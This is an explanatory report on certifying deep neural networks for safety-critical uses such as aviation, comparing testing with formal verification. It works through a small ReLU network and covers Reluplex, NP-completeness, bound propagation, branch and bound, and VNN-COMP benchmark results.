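# Certifying deep neural networks: testing and formal verification

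## What certifying a neural network means

A deep neural network (DNN) is a function built from layers of simple units, called neurons, whose numerical weights are set by training on data. Engineers use DNNs to recognise objects in camera images, find a runway during a landing approach and steer road vehicles. If a product's failure could kill someone, the product usually has to be certified before deployment, which means the manufacturer must show an authority that the product meets its requirements.

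Researchers have proposed two ways to show this for DNNs. Formal verification either proves, mathematically or algorithmically, that a stated property holds for every input in a stated region, or finds an input that violates it. Testing runs the network on a finite set of inputs and judges the outputs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reviews both as certification techniques, and most of the definitions below follow it.

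### What an authority asks for

Aviation has unusually explicit certification rules. In the European Union, an aircraft's design needs a type certificate under Article 11 of Regulation 2018/1139, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reproduces in *Airworthiness and environmental protection* (2018). In the United States, the applicant must show that the aircraft meets the applicable requirements and any special conditions that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prescribes, according to eCFR's *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations*. Section 21.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also requires the applicant to submit the means by which it has shown compliance. So besides being safe, the product needs an argument for its safety that the authority can inspect.

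Authorities mostly leave the form of that argument open. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), the FAA and EASA recognise certain industry standards as acceptable means of compliance, then agree with each applicant on which ones to use. The applicant breaks the aircraft down into functions and uses how each could fail, and how bad the failure would be, to set a tolerable failure probability and a level of rigour for the development work. In the paper's illustrative analysis of a landing system, an erroneous pitch angle, which could be catastrophic, is allowed once in a billion approaches. The learned model, which detects the runway, may fail to do so once in ten thousand, because other parts of the aircraft check its output and it does not operate the controls.

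### Why tracing requirements to code breaks down

The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C. It requires developers to link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the results of those tests. The links must run in both directions. If a requirement calls for a warning below a certain height, a reviewer can trace it to the comparison in the code that triggers the warning. The reviewer can also trace code back to the requirements, which exposes any code that no requirement explains.

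A network's code offers very little to trace to requirements. It repeats the same multiplications, additions and simple function, and a network trained for a quite different task could run on the same code. What the network does depends on its weights, and Durand and colleagues give three reasons why weights do not map to requirements. First, there are often millions of weights, and different inputs use different subsets of them, so in their view nobody can trace the effect of a single weight on the output. Second, training sets the weights, whereas an engineer would derive a conventional parameter from physics or a requirement, so any trace would have to pass through the training data. Third, the intermediate layers build representations that people cannot interpret.

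The first of these is too strong if taken literally, because training works by computing how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error on given examples. But nobody can name the requirement that a given weight serves, and DO-178C needs that link.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, reach the same conclusion and add a problem with the tests. In ordinary software, code that no requirements-based test has run may hide unintended behaviour. In a network, almost any input runs all the code, and they cite a case where one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. They also found a way to avoid the tracing problem, but only for software whose failure would have minor consequences. They treat the trained network as a detailed requirement, and DO-178C sets no objectives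 for detailed requirements at that level.

In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA kept requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole but conceded that existing methods need significant changes for the layers of a design that rely on learning. It proposed adding "learning assurance", which is planned and systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model performs well enough on new data and under disturbance. EASA (2026) told a conference of civil aviation directors that a learned model's behaviour may still be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts, and that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and the training.

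### The network as a mathematical object

The networks in most of this literature are feedforward: values pass from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output layer, with no loops. Each neuron takes the values v₁, v₂, … of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products and a constant called the bias:

u = bias + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

In a hidden layer, the neuron then applies an activation function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. The output layer applies no activation function. A classifier has one output per label, and the label with the largest output is its prediction.

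A network small enough to work through by hand will serve for the examples from here on. Its first layers come from two examples in the review by Huang and colleagues. There are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and all biases are zero. The first hidden layer computes

- a = ReLU(4x₁ + x₂)
- b = ReLU(−2x₂)
- c = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

and the second computes

- p = ReLU(2a − 7b + c)
- q = ReLU(3a + 6b − 5c)
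- r = ReLU(−a + 4b + 9c)

The review gives no weights for the output layer, so this report completes the network with two outputs, y₁ = p + 15q for label 1 and y₂ = r for label 2.

For the input (0, 1), the sums in the first layer are 1, −2 and 1, so after ReLU a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. The sums in the second layer are 2 + 1 = 3, 3 − 5 = −2 and −1 + 9 = 8, which gives p = 3, q = 0 and r = 8. The outputs are y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 8, and the network assigns label 2.

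### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the network labels differently from the original, although a person would label both the same. The change need not be deliberate. In examples from Huang and colleagues, changing one pixel of a traffic-light image changes the network's answer from green to red, and misspelling two words in a medical record changes it from positive to negative.

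Researchers define "slightly" by measuring the distance between two inputs, usually with an Lp norm. For example, the coordinates of (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.8) differ by 0.1 and 0.2. The L1 distance is the sum of these differences, 0.3. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, about 0.22. The L∞ distance is the largest single difference, 0.2. The L0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ, 2. For an image, an L∞ distance of 0.01 means that every pixel may change by up to a hundredth of the brightness scale.

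A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives every input within distance d of x the same label as x. In symbols, label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d.

Testing a network also requires a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output on a test input is correct. For images the real oracle is a person, but a person can't judge millions of inputs. The usual substitute is to start from an input with a known correct label and assume that everything within distance d of it should have the same label. This assumption matches human judgement only loosely. If d is too large, the region includes images that a person would label differently, yet many harmless changes lie far outside any small d. Huang and colleagues cite a driving network that steered left instead of right after researchers added rain to the scene. Rain alters many pixels, but a human driver would still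 have steered right. Durand and colleagues make a similar complaint about most verification methods, which handle pixel noise but miss changes in brightness or scale.

### Two meanings of "certified"

The word "certified" has a second use in this literature, which causes confusion. Certified robustness is a proved bound on how far an input can be changed without changing the network's answer. Huang and colleagues open with certification by an aviation authority, and in the same document they review work on certified robustness under the heading "Certified Adversarial Defence".

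Certifying a neural network can mean having a third party approve it or proving a property such as a robustness bound, and the two have little in common. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) quotes a standard definition of the first sense, which requires an outside body to confirm in writing that what is being certified meets its requirements. The paper reviewed 217 papers and found that no certification method in this sense existed at the time for software built on machine learning, although methods for proving robustness bounds were already plentiful.

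A robustness certificate, by contrast, is a theorem about one network and one region of inputs, and anyone with the right program can produce it. It does not imply that the network is any good, since a network that gives every input label 1 is robust at every distance but would be useless in an aircraft. An applicant might well submit robustness proofs to an authority, but only alongside evidence that the labels are right and that the rest of the system copes when they are wrong. From here on, "certification" means approval by an authority, and the proved bound is called "certified robustness".

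### What a proof covers and what a test covers

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the verification problem in its standard form. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ of the output, the task is to decide whether ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X. In practice, a verifier, the program that does this, looks for a counterexample, which is an x in X for which ψ fails. If it establishes that none exists, it has proved the property.

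A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property has been proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute an outer estimate of the network's possible outputs, report success if the whole estimate satisfies the property, and otherwise return "unknown".

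A test checks whether a network meets a requirement at one input. Suppose the small network must assign label 2 to every input within L∞ distance 0.2 of (0, 1), and a tester increases x₁ in steps of 0.1.

| Input | a, b, c | p, q, r | y₁, y₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 | 3, 8 | 2 |
| (0.1, 1) | 1.4, 0, 0.9 | 3.7, 0, 6.7 | 3.7, 6.7 | 2 |
| (0.2, 1) | 1.8, 0, 0.8 | 4.4, 1.4, 5.4 | 25.4, 5.4 | 1 |

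The third input is a counterexample, so it conclusively refutes the requirement. A tester who stopped after two inputs could not have predicted this failure from the outputs. The lead of label 2 over label 1 had shrunk from 5 to 3, and a straight line through those values gives a lead of 1 at x₁ = 0.2, which would still be a pass. Instead, label 2 trails by 20. The neuron q gave zero on both of the first inputs, but it switches on somewhere between x₁ = 0.1 and x₁ = 0.2 and enters y₁ with a weight of 15.

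If the requirement had been a distance of 0.1, every test would have passed, but infinitely many inputs would have remained untested. A digital image has finitely many neighbours, but still far too many to test. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image may stay the same or move one grey level up or down, the image has about 10³⁷⁴ variants. A test suite therefore always needs a further argument about the untested inputs. In safety engineering, such an argument belongs in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Huang and colleagues describe testing as a way to support an assurance case with less computation than proof requires, but without the guarantee that proof provides.

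A proof covers every input in the region, but only for the property that somebody wrote down. Proving that a network is robust to pixel noise around one image doesn't show how it behaves in rain or around any other image. A developer who proves local robustness at a thousand test images has covered a thousand small regions and, as with testing, still needs an argument about the images the camera will deliver.

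Vorobyov and Ilyushin call standard testing fundamentally insufficient for safety-critical uses, because a test checks one input and not the whole admissible set. They are right if a requirement must hold for every input. But the requirements in the landing example set a rate, such as one missed runway in ten thousand approaches, and that rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs in service. Testing can estimate it if the test inputs match the proportions the aircraft will meet, whereas a robustness proof contains no information about those proportions.

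## How formal verification proves a property of a network

A verifier takes an input region and a property of the output, and searches the region for a counterexample. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses local robustness as an inequality. The margin, which is the output for the reference input's label minus the largest rival output, must be positive at every input in the region.

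The small network from the previous section assigns label 2 to the reference input (0, 1). At distance 0.1, the region is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.1 and 0.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, because inputs must stay between 0 and 1. The margin is y₂ − y₁, so a counterexample is any pair (x₁, x₂) in the region with y₁ ≥ y₂. With ten labels, the verifier would have to rule out counterexamples for each of the nine other labels.

Properties other than robustness also fit this scheme. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a logic that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", and lets formulas refer to a network's outputs. The logic can express fairness, such as the requirement that two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature like gender get the same decision. It can also express that two networks give the same labels throughout a region, which would let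 an engineer replace a large network with a smaller equivalent. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any statement in this logic about ReLU networks, but the proof does not show that the algorithm will finish in a useful time.

### Writing a ReLU as constraints

Apart from its activation functions, a network consists of linear equations. Verification would be easy without ReLUs, because linear programming can find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, or show that none exist, in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size).

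A ReLU adds a choice. Write u for the weighted sum that enters the neuron and v for the value that leaves it. The neuron is on if u is positive, so that v = u, and off otherwise, so that v = 0. Mixed-integer linear programming extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers, and one such variable t, equal to 0 or 1, is enough to express the choice. Huang and colleagues give the encoding, which they take from work by Lomuscio and Maganti:

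- v ≥ u
- v ≥ 0
- v ≤ u + M·t
- v ≤ M·(1 − t)

M is a constant at least as large as any absolute value u can take. When t = 0, the third line becomes v ≤ u, which together with the first gives v = u. The neuron is then on, and the second line ensures that u is not negative. When t = 1, the fourth line becomes v ≤ 0, which together with the second gives v = 0. The neuron is then off, and the first line ensures that u is not positive.

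An engineer can use a general-purpose solver to minimise the margin subject to these constraints, four for each neuron. A positive minimum proves the property. The solver usually starts by letting t take fractional values, which gives a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. It then fixes the t variables at 0 or 1, one after another, until the bound is tight enough to decide whether the property holds. A needlessly large M weakens the bound, because a fractional t then allows v to be far larger than any value the neuron could output.

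### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead changed the solver, starting from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a provisional value. These values satisfy all the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. Simplex then repairs one violation at a time by moving another variable that still has room to move. It stops when every value is in range, or when a variable is out of range and no other variable has room to move to correct it, which proves that the constraints have no solution.

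Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, the sum u and the value v, and temporarily allows v ≠ ReLU(u). When it finds such a pair, it repairs it by changing u or v, the same way it repairs a range violation.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons with sums u₁ = x and u₂ = −x, and the output v₁ + v₂. The search is for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. It runs as follows:

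1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal v₁ + v₂, so Reluplex raises v₁ to 0.5.
3. Now v₁ = 0.5 but u₁ = 0, so Reluplex raises u₁ to 0.5.
4. Since u₁ = x and u₂ = −x, the input becomes 0.5 and u₂ becomes −0.5.
5. The second pair already agrees, because v₂ = 0 = ReLU(−0.5). Every constraint holds, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

Reluplex solved this query without deciding in advance which neurons were on. Sometimes, though, repairs keep undoing one another. After five repairs to the same neuron, the implementation splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and another with it off. Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, which may determine whether other neurons are on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the rest. If a contradiction appears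 after eight nested splits but already follows from the first five, Reluplex discards the last three at once.

Katz and colleagues prove that these rules are sound and complete, assuming exact arithmetic. Their program used floating-point numbers for speed, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

The same paper argues that verification, posed as the question of whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

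To show hardness, Katz and colleagues translate a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three terms, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not A" as 1 − A. For a clause with terms s₁, s₂ and s₃ it computes

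1 − ReLU(1 − s₁ − s₂ − s₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses. For a formula with n clauses, an input that gives the output n is a satisfying choice, so a verifier that always found such inputs quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Nobody has an algorithm that does this for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

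Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and closed two gaps in the original proof. The first arises because a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues had added neurons to exclude these inputs, but some in-between values still passed. Sälzer and Lange instead use the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

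The other gap is that Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the short evidence, without showing that it has few enough digits to count as short. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of which neurons are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a matching counterexample or rule one out. Verification therefore takes only polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty comes much more from the number of on/off combinations, which can double with every neuron, than from the infinite number of inputs.

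The problem stays NP-hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves it for networks in which no neuron has more than two inputs with non-zero weights. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes all the variables of a 3-SAT formula as a single input number, written in base 4, where the digit 1 stands for true and 3 for false. Its hardness proof applies to a version of the problem that allows only inputs of this form.

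All these results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas, and a network trained to recognise digits may be far easier to verify. The small network's six ReLUs have 64 possible on/off combinations, but the next calculations show that only two need checking at the distances used here. Ren and colleagues ran a leading verifier on five image classifiers and report search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases, far fewer than the number of possible on/off combinations, which doubles with every neuron.

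Unless 3-SAT has a fast algorithm, no verifier can be fast, sound and complete on every network. A verifier that succeeds on one network may therefore fail on another. In practice, a complete verifier runs with a time limit and may reach it without an answer.

Counterexamples are also easier to check than proofs of robustness, which matters for certification. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is robust is co-NP-complete, meaning that the complementary problem of deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. An authority can confirm a counterexample by running the network once. No known kind of evidence for a true robustness claim is always short, and a full record of the cases may be enormous. The authority would have to trust the verifier or check that record with a separate program. Katz and colleagues listed such externally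 checkable proofs as future work.

### Bounding the outputs with intervals

A verifier can avoid the on/off combinations altogether by computing bounds on the outputs. Interval bound propagation does this one layer at a time. To find the lowest possible sum entering a neuron, it multiplies each positive weight by the lowest value of its input and each negative weight by the highest. For the highest sum it does the reverse. At distance 0.1 the small network gives these ranges:

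| Neuron | Sum | Range of the sum | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| b | −2x₂ | −2 to −1.8 | 0 |
| c | −x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| p | 2a − 7b + c | 2.6 to 3.8 | 2.6 to 3.8 |
| q | 3a + 6b − 5c | −2.3 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| r | −a + 4b + 9c | 5.8 to 8.1 | 5.8 to 8.1 |

Neuron b is off everywhere in the region, and a, c, p and r are on everywhere. Only q could be on for some inputs and off for others. The output y₁ = p + 15q is at most 3.8 + 3 = 6.8, and y₂ = r is at least 5.8, so the margin y₂ − y₁ is at least −1.0. Because this lower bound is negative, it does not prove the property. It does not refute the property either, because there may be no input in the region with a margin that low.

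In this case no input does. For q to equal 0.2, a must be 1.4 and c must be 0.8 at the same time. But a reaches 1.4 only when x₂ = 1, and c falls to 0.8 only when x₂ = 0.9. Interval arithmetic treats a and c as independent, even though they depend on the same inputs.

The loss of precision tends to grow with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks across two graphics processors and replaced some of the tighter intermediate bounds with intervals to reduce communication between the processors. On digit-recognition networks from a verification competition, the final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a network labelled as having four layers and by almost 800 in one labelled as having six. The bounds were still correct, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything.

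### Keeping the inputs in view

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by expressing each neuron in terms of the original inputs. In the region at distance 0.1, a and c are on and b is off, so a = 4x₁ + x₂ and c = −x₁ + x₂ exactly. The sum entering q is then

3(4x₁ + x₂) − 5(−x₁ + x₂) = 17x₁ − 2x₂.

Its largest value, at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, is 1.7 − 1.8 = −0.1, so q is off throughout the region and contributes nothing to y₁. The old intervals for p and r now give a margin of at least 5.8 − 3.8 = 2.0, which proves that the network assigns label 2 to every input in the region. Carrying the expressions through to the outputs gives the exact margin, y₂ − y₁ = −20x₁ + 5x₂, which is at least 2.5 throughout the region.

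This worked without approximation because every neuron turned out to be settled. At distance 0.11 the sum entering q runs from −2 to 0.09, and q is undecided. CROWN, a family of methods that Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe, deals with such a neuron by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. If the sum u lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive, then

λu ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ h(u − l)/(h − l)

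for any slope λ from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the point where u = l and the ReLU gives 0 to the point where u = h and it gives h.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin, replacing each neuron with a line until only the inputs remain. To get a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower line for a neuron that raises the margin and the upper line for one that reduces it. In the small network, q reduces the margin, so CROWN uses the upper line, q ≤ 0.043 × (17x₁ − 2x₂ + 2), with the slope rounded. The margin is therefore at least 0.90, which proves label 2 at distance 0.11 as well.

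The choice of the slope λ affects how tight the bounds are. A variant called α-CROWN tunes λ for each neuron using gradients, as in training. Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a badly tuned λ may prevent a proof but can't produce a false one.

In this example, the straight line happened to give an exact bound because it meets the ReLU at the worst input. A large network has many undecided neurons whose worst inputs differ. CROWN adds up the slack from all of them, so the bound can be negative even if the property is true.

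### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem and try again on the parts. Ren and colleagues set out the procedure, called branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the whole problem. If it is positive, stop, because the property is proved.
2. Otherwise pick an undecided neuron and create two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
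3. Compute a bound for each case. Drop every case with a positive bound, and split the others again.
4. If no cases remain, the property is proved. If every neuron in some case is fixed and the margin can still be negative, the property is false.

The procedure ends because a network has finitely many neurons, and once all of them are fixed, the case is linear and has an exact answer. Most cases are resolved much earlier, since fixing a neuron removes its slack and often fixes others too. Ren and colleagues found that the bound never fell along 72% to 99% of the paths through the search trees, depending on the network. Their tool uses this by fixing several neurons at once, and it reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

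In the small network, splitting q into its off and on cases is enough to find the exact distance at which robustness ends. With q off, the margin is −20x₁ + 5x₂. With q on, y₁ gains 15 × (17x₁ − 2x₂), and the margin becomes −275x₁ + 35x₂. Both expressions fall as x₁ rises and as x₂ falls, so the worst input at distance d is the corner (d, 1 − d). At that corner, q switches on when d passes 2/19, about 0.105. Beyond that distance, the margin at the corner is 35 − 310d, which reaches zero at d = 7/62, about 0.113. The network assigns label 2 at every smaller distance, and a counterexample exists at any larger distance.

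At distance 0.2, the input (0.2, 1) from the previous section is a counterexample, with outputs 25.4 and 5.4. A verifier that minimised the margin would return a worse counterexample, (0.2, 0.8), with outputs 30.8 and 3.8.

A verifier can also split the input region. Intervals failed on the region at distance 0.1 as a whole, but they succeed after two cuts:

| Part of the region | Highest y₁ | Lowest y₂ | Margin at least |
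|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ up to 0.05 | 3.4 | 6.45 | 3.05 |
| x₁ from 0.05, x₂ from 0.95 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| x₁ from 0.05, x₂ up to 0.95 | 4.35 | 5.85 | 1.5 |

According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, splitting the input ranges suits control tasks, which have few inputs. Halving the range of every pixel in a 28-by-28 image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, so verifiers of image classifiers mostly split neurons instead.

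The most successful tools combine these ideas. In β-CROWN, extra variables carry each on/off decision into the bound calculation, so the verifier need not solve a separate linear program for each case. A graphics processor can then bound thousands of cases together. In exact arithmetic, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer encoding | Yes | Yes |
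| Reluplex | Yes | Yes |
| Interval bounds | Yes | No |
| CROWN and α-CROWN | Yes | No |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | Yes | Yes |

For a developer who wants a proof, completeness matters less than the table may suggest. If an incomplete method proves the property in a second, that proof is enough, whereas a complete method can run out of time without proving anything. Completeness helps when the bounds are inconclusive, because the verifier can continue until it finds either a proof or a real counterexample that the developer can study.

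### A proof is only as good as the property

Someone has to specify the property that a verification algorithm should prove, however good the algorithm is. Bollig illustrates why this is difficult with an animal classifier, which is correct if it labels a dog as a dog. It is extremely hard to define mathematically which images show a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network to classify them.

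Local robustness avoids this difficulty because it doesn't specify the correct answer. As the previous section explained, proving it therefore doesn't show that the labels are right or that the network works in rain. Katz and colleagues also define global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, to give similar outputs. Checking it takes two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks. A classifier that distinguishes red from green must also change its answer somewhere, so even a good network gives different labels to inputs just on either side of that boundary.

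Engineers can write more meaningful properties when the inputs are physical quantities. The main test case for Reluplex was a set of prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Their inputs include the distance, angle and speed of the other aircraft, so a requirement like "never report that the way is clear when the other aircraft is close and straight ahead" translates directly into inequalities.

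The specification itself can be wrong. One property stated that if an intruding aircraft was distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The verifier had correctly exposed a mistake in the requirement. A requirement too weak to exclude dangerous behaviour is harder to notice, because the verifier then returns a proof instead of a counterexample that would prompt someone to recheck the requirement.

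The properties in that study also concern the system's advice, while its purpose is to keep aircraft apart. Connecting the two requires a model of how aircraft move and respond to the advice. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier analysis of the aircraft's motion, but left this for future work.

Nobody has inequalities that describe every image of a red light, so the developer of a road vehicle's camera system can only specify that images within a small distance of a given image get the same label as that image. Proving this property doesn't show that the label is correct. For example, the proof for the small network establishes that every input within 0.1 of (0, 1) gets label 2, and it would still be valid if the correct label there were 1.

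## What verification tools achieve in benchmarks, and where their proofs fail

### The aircraft networks, then and now

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. They tested ten properties, not all of which applied to every network, in a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five.

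Reluplex proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing in, taking about 11 minutes per network. For 41 networks, it also proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These proofs took two hours and 40 minutes on average, and Reluplex did not finish on the other four networks.

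These networks are now easy to verify. They are a benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, which checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The tool PyRAT needed 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per network on the ceiling property. Better hardware explains part of the gain, since PyRAT ran on a server with a graphics processor.

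### How the competition works

Tool developers, other academics and companies propose the benchmarks, and the participating teams vote on which ones go into the main track. Each benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost.

A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect result, and gets none for a timeout. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

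For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample one of them supplied. If the counterexample violates the property, they penalise the tool that reported a proof. A false proof therefore goes unpenalised unless another tool finds a counterexample.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The competition grew to 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which combines the bounds and the branching described in the previous section, won in both years. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also list it as the winner from 2021 to 2024.

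Vibecheck, a first-time entrant, came second in 2026. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It scored 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it.

### What the tools solved in 2026

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck solved 92% and PyRAT 79%. But 1,080 of the instances come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%.

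The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks. Where the limits may vary between instances, it gives the average.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about the advice | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Same label for reworded sentences | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
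| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label under pixel noise | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Same label under pixel noise | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Certified training | Not stated | Same label under pixel noise | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label under pixel noise | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Same label when one or more pixels change | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
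| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label under pixel noise | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

An instance counts as "solved" if a tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A developer looking for evidence of safety cares about the proofs, which made up 59% of all instances. On the traffic-sign networks, no tool proved any property. On a benchmark of small image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons, α,β-CROWN solved 152 of 180 instances, with 127 counterexamples and 25 proofs.

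Even that figure isn't an estimate of the share of a product's inputs that a verifier could handle, because the benchmark designers chose the instances for their difficulty. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify. The vision transformer set also leaves out images for which a search found a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, including both of these. That probably matters less than it sounds, since other teams had to vote for them and α,β-CROWN didn't come first on all seven.

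These proofs also cover only small regions. In MetaRoom, which simulates a robot's camera indoors, typical movements are 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is invisible to a person.

### Network size is a poor guide to difficulty

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the competition's properties for VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with about 13.6 million ReLUs, counted from its published design. Huang and colleagues' estimate that bounding methods can handle about 10,000 hidden neurons is now far too low.

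Those properties range from a change in one pixel to a change in all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, most neurons in the early layers keep fixed values, so the verifier has little left to bound. Similarly, α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 instances on image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but those networks have only five inputs. It failed on 77 of the 200 vision transformer instances, even though those networks are about a thousand times smaller.

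The ReluSplitter benchmark uses a program that makes networks harder to verify without changing their outputs, by increasing the number of neurons that a verifier can't determine to be on or off. On a set of 120 instances that included both rewritten networks and their originals, the top two tools solved every instance, but PyRAT solved only 94.

Developers can push in the other direction and train a network to be easy to verify. This costs accuracy. The certified training benchmark uses six networks trained this way, and its author ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the label is correct and the verifier proves that it stays the same within the stated distance. Results for three of the networks were as follows:

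| Images and distance | Correct label | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

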